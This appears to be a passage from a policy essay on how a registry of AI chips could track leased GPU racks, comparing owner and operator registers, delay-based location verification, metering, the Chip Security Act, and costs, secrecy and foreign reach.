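A register that records only owners would have two entries for these six events. It would list the SPV for three years, during which the rack had two users, stood in two places and for a time had no operator. The lender would never appear, although its claim lasted from the purchase until the sale repaid the loan.

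The default changes nothing at the site, but it gives the SPV the right to repossess the rack, so it is a sign to a regulator that the chips may soon move. The risk of smuggling is probably highest at repossession, when the rack is switched off in a warehouse, no operator is responsible for it, and the owner wants to sell quickly. Adding a location field would help only if the rules required an update for every move, and the update that Scher and Thiergart describe follows a sale.

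Some changes of control would not appear in the register even at resale. If the SPV defaulted on its own loan, the lenders might sell the shares in the SPV instead of the rack, as CoreWeave's lenders could do with its subsidiaries. The register would stay the same because the SPV would still hold title, but different people would decide what happened to the machine.

Repairs change the hardware while the parties stay the same. CNAS assumed that about 5% of data-centre GPUs fail each year, which would mean replacing three or four of the rack's GPUs annually. If the million TPUs that Anthropic will lease fail at the same rate, the SPV's list of serial numbers would need 50,000 corrections a year.

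### Checks that do not depend on title

A chip can report its location regardless of who owns it. Researchers favour a method usually called ping-based or delay-based verification, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go both ways. Using several servers narrows down the area where the chip could be.

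IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that software to verify chips' locations would be feasible and relatively cheap in the near future, and would work better alongside a central registry. According to Ansari, setup and upkeep might cost less than $1 million over several years. But the method is imprecise. It might show that a chip had left Malaysia, but would probably not reveal that SpaceX had moved a rack between two buildings in Memphis. It also fails while a chip is switched off, as in the warehouse.

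The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body that includes Nvidia, wrote in March 2026 that the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a member of Congress who cosponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this, but on 30 November it announced that some cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies which chips they have and where. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Although this is fewer than half the number in Colossus 1, it makes the claim that tracking is infeasible hard to defend.

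The checks are less certain to withstand deliberate cheating, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could have another machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect a robust system to take two to four years. They assume that a government is trying to defeat it, and a government would usually have more money and skill than a smuggler.

A chip's location, even if correct, does not identify its user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving a US company's regional customers or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason not to rely on location alone, but a weaker reason not to collect it, because an inspector who knows the location knows which building to visit and whose customer records to request.

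Lessors could use the same checks to enforce limits on where chips may go, because they would soon receive an automatic alert if a chip moved a long distance. The operator would have to agree to run the software and share the results.

Metering would count the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters that record operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults. Ansari considers them a weak defence against an operator who wants to cheat. A secure meter still needs research, and Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to reach enough chips. Even on the faster schedule, enough chips would not have the meter until about mid-2032, after a five-year lease that began today had ended.

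A meter also could not identify users by itself. If a rack performs 10²⁴ operations in a month, the count does not show how many were for the lessee and how many for the start-up. The operator's billing records normally would, and cloud companies already keep them.

The Chip Security Act would help to locate diverted chips but not to disable them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting. Such a licence would affect leases much more than a registry would, because whoever could withhold it could switch off hardware owned by one company and housed in another's building. Lenders might want that power after a default, but lessees would have reason to worry that a licence could be refused by mistake or for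 political reasons.

### Cost, secrecy and reach

The cost to the government is a fairly weak objection. CNAS estimated that the full inspection programme would cost about $11 million a year, or $11.8 million with 5,000 inspections, roughly enough for 10 million exported chips. It assumed that an owner could post a single GPU for $50. Many newer GPUs sit on boards in liquid-cooled racks, so inspectors would have to travel more often, and the operator would bear the cost of any interruption. Inspecting a rack on site would at least let inspectors check 72 GPUs in one visit.

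Companies have better grounds to worry about trade secrets. A registry with a user field would show how much computing power each AI developer had and from whom it rented. Lessors and site hosts do not need this information, and competitors would find it valuable. Regulators could give each party access only to its own entries and publish totals, as the EU does with its data-centre figures. The EU also lets some operators collect tenants' data anonymously, but a chip registry could not do the same without losing the user's name.

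A chip registry would attract thieves, saboteurs and foreign intelligence services. The addresses of most large data centres are already public, so the sensitive information is exactly what hardware each site holds and who uses it. A regulator could store the records of sites, hardware and users separately and combine them only for an investigation. This would limit the damage from a single breach, though the regulator could still leak the combined records.

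Outdated entries are harder to prevent. Aircraft lessors keep the International Registry current because an unregistered interest may lose its priority. A chip registry would offer no such incentive unless lawmakers created one. For example, if the law held buyers and lenders responsible for errors they failed to check for, they could refuse to pay until the entry was correct. Random inspections would catch some of the remaining errors.

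The most serious limit on a registry is its reach abroad. A US law can bind a US manufacturer at the first sale, and fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at the relevant level when Shavit wrote. Later sales between foreign companies are much harder to track. Smugglers will not register their chips, so a registry helps mainly by showing which chips are missing from their last known owner. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, covers chips sent abroad but not the clusters of SpaceX, Anthropic and Meta inside the United States.

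### Registering the owner, the operator or both

A register of owners would be the simplest to run. It would need few updates, because there are few large lessors and title rarely changes, and it would help to trace who had financed the hardware. But if a regulator wanted to inspect or stop a cluster, the registered owner it contacted would be a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that would first have to ask someone else.

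A registry could list the operators of AI chips, who have staff at the site and can count the machines, admit inspectors and say which customers are using them. This works less well where two companies share the operator's role, as Fluidstack and Anthropic probably will, and it would not track chips in storage.

Registering both parties solves these problems, but each may assume that the other has reported a change. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making one entity responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even if the chip changes hands several times. The entity could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. This suits leases because the same entity would remain responsible through every event in the rack example. It would still depend on the parties to tell it about a new lease or a planned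 move.

Under the Chip Security Act, chipmakers would track their chips and report suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. They know their products best, but reporting a customer could cost Nvidia money because it has invested in Valor's fund, guaranteed buildings for OpenAI and promised to buy spare capacity from GMI Cloud. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers for location checks, to avoid such conflicts of interest.

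Whoever keeps the register, the law would also have to make one party to the lease responsible for reporting changes. Shavit's plan has a useful rule for unfinished chips that go missing on the way to the buyer, which holds the most recent holder responsible. If the same rule applied to the rack, the SPV would be responsible until the AI company's contractor accepted delivery. The contractor would then be responsible until the SPV or a new operator took possession. A bankrupt operator may have nobody left to file a report, so the owner would need to do it instead.

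The owner could supply the title and the reference number of any financing statement, and the operator could supply the location and the user. Customers change too often for every rental to be worth recording, so the registry could cover only rentals above a threshold, such as the one in the new export rule. It takes five GB200 racks to exceed that threshold, so the register would include Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 but not the start-up renting a single GB200 rack.
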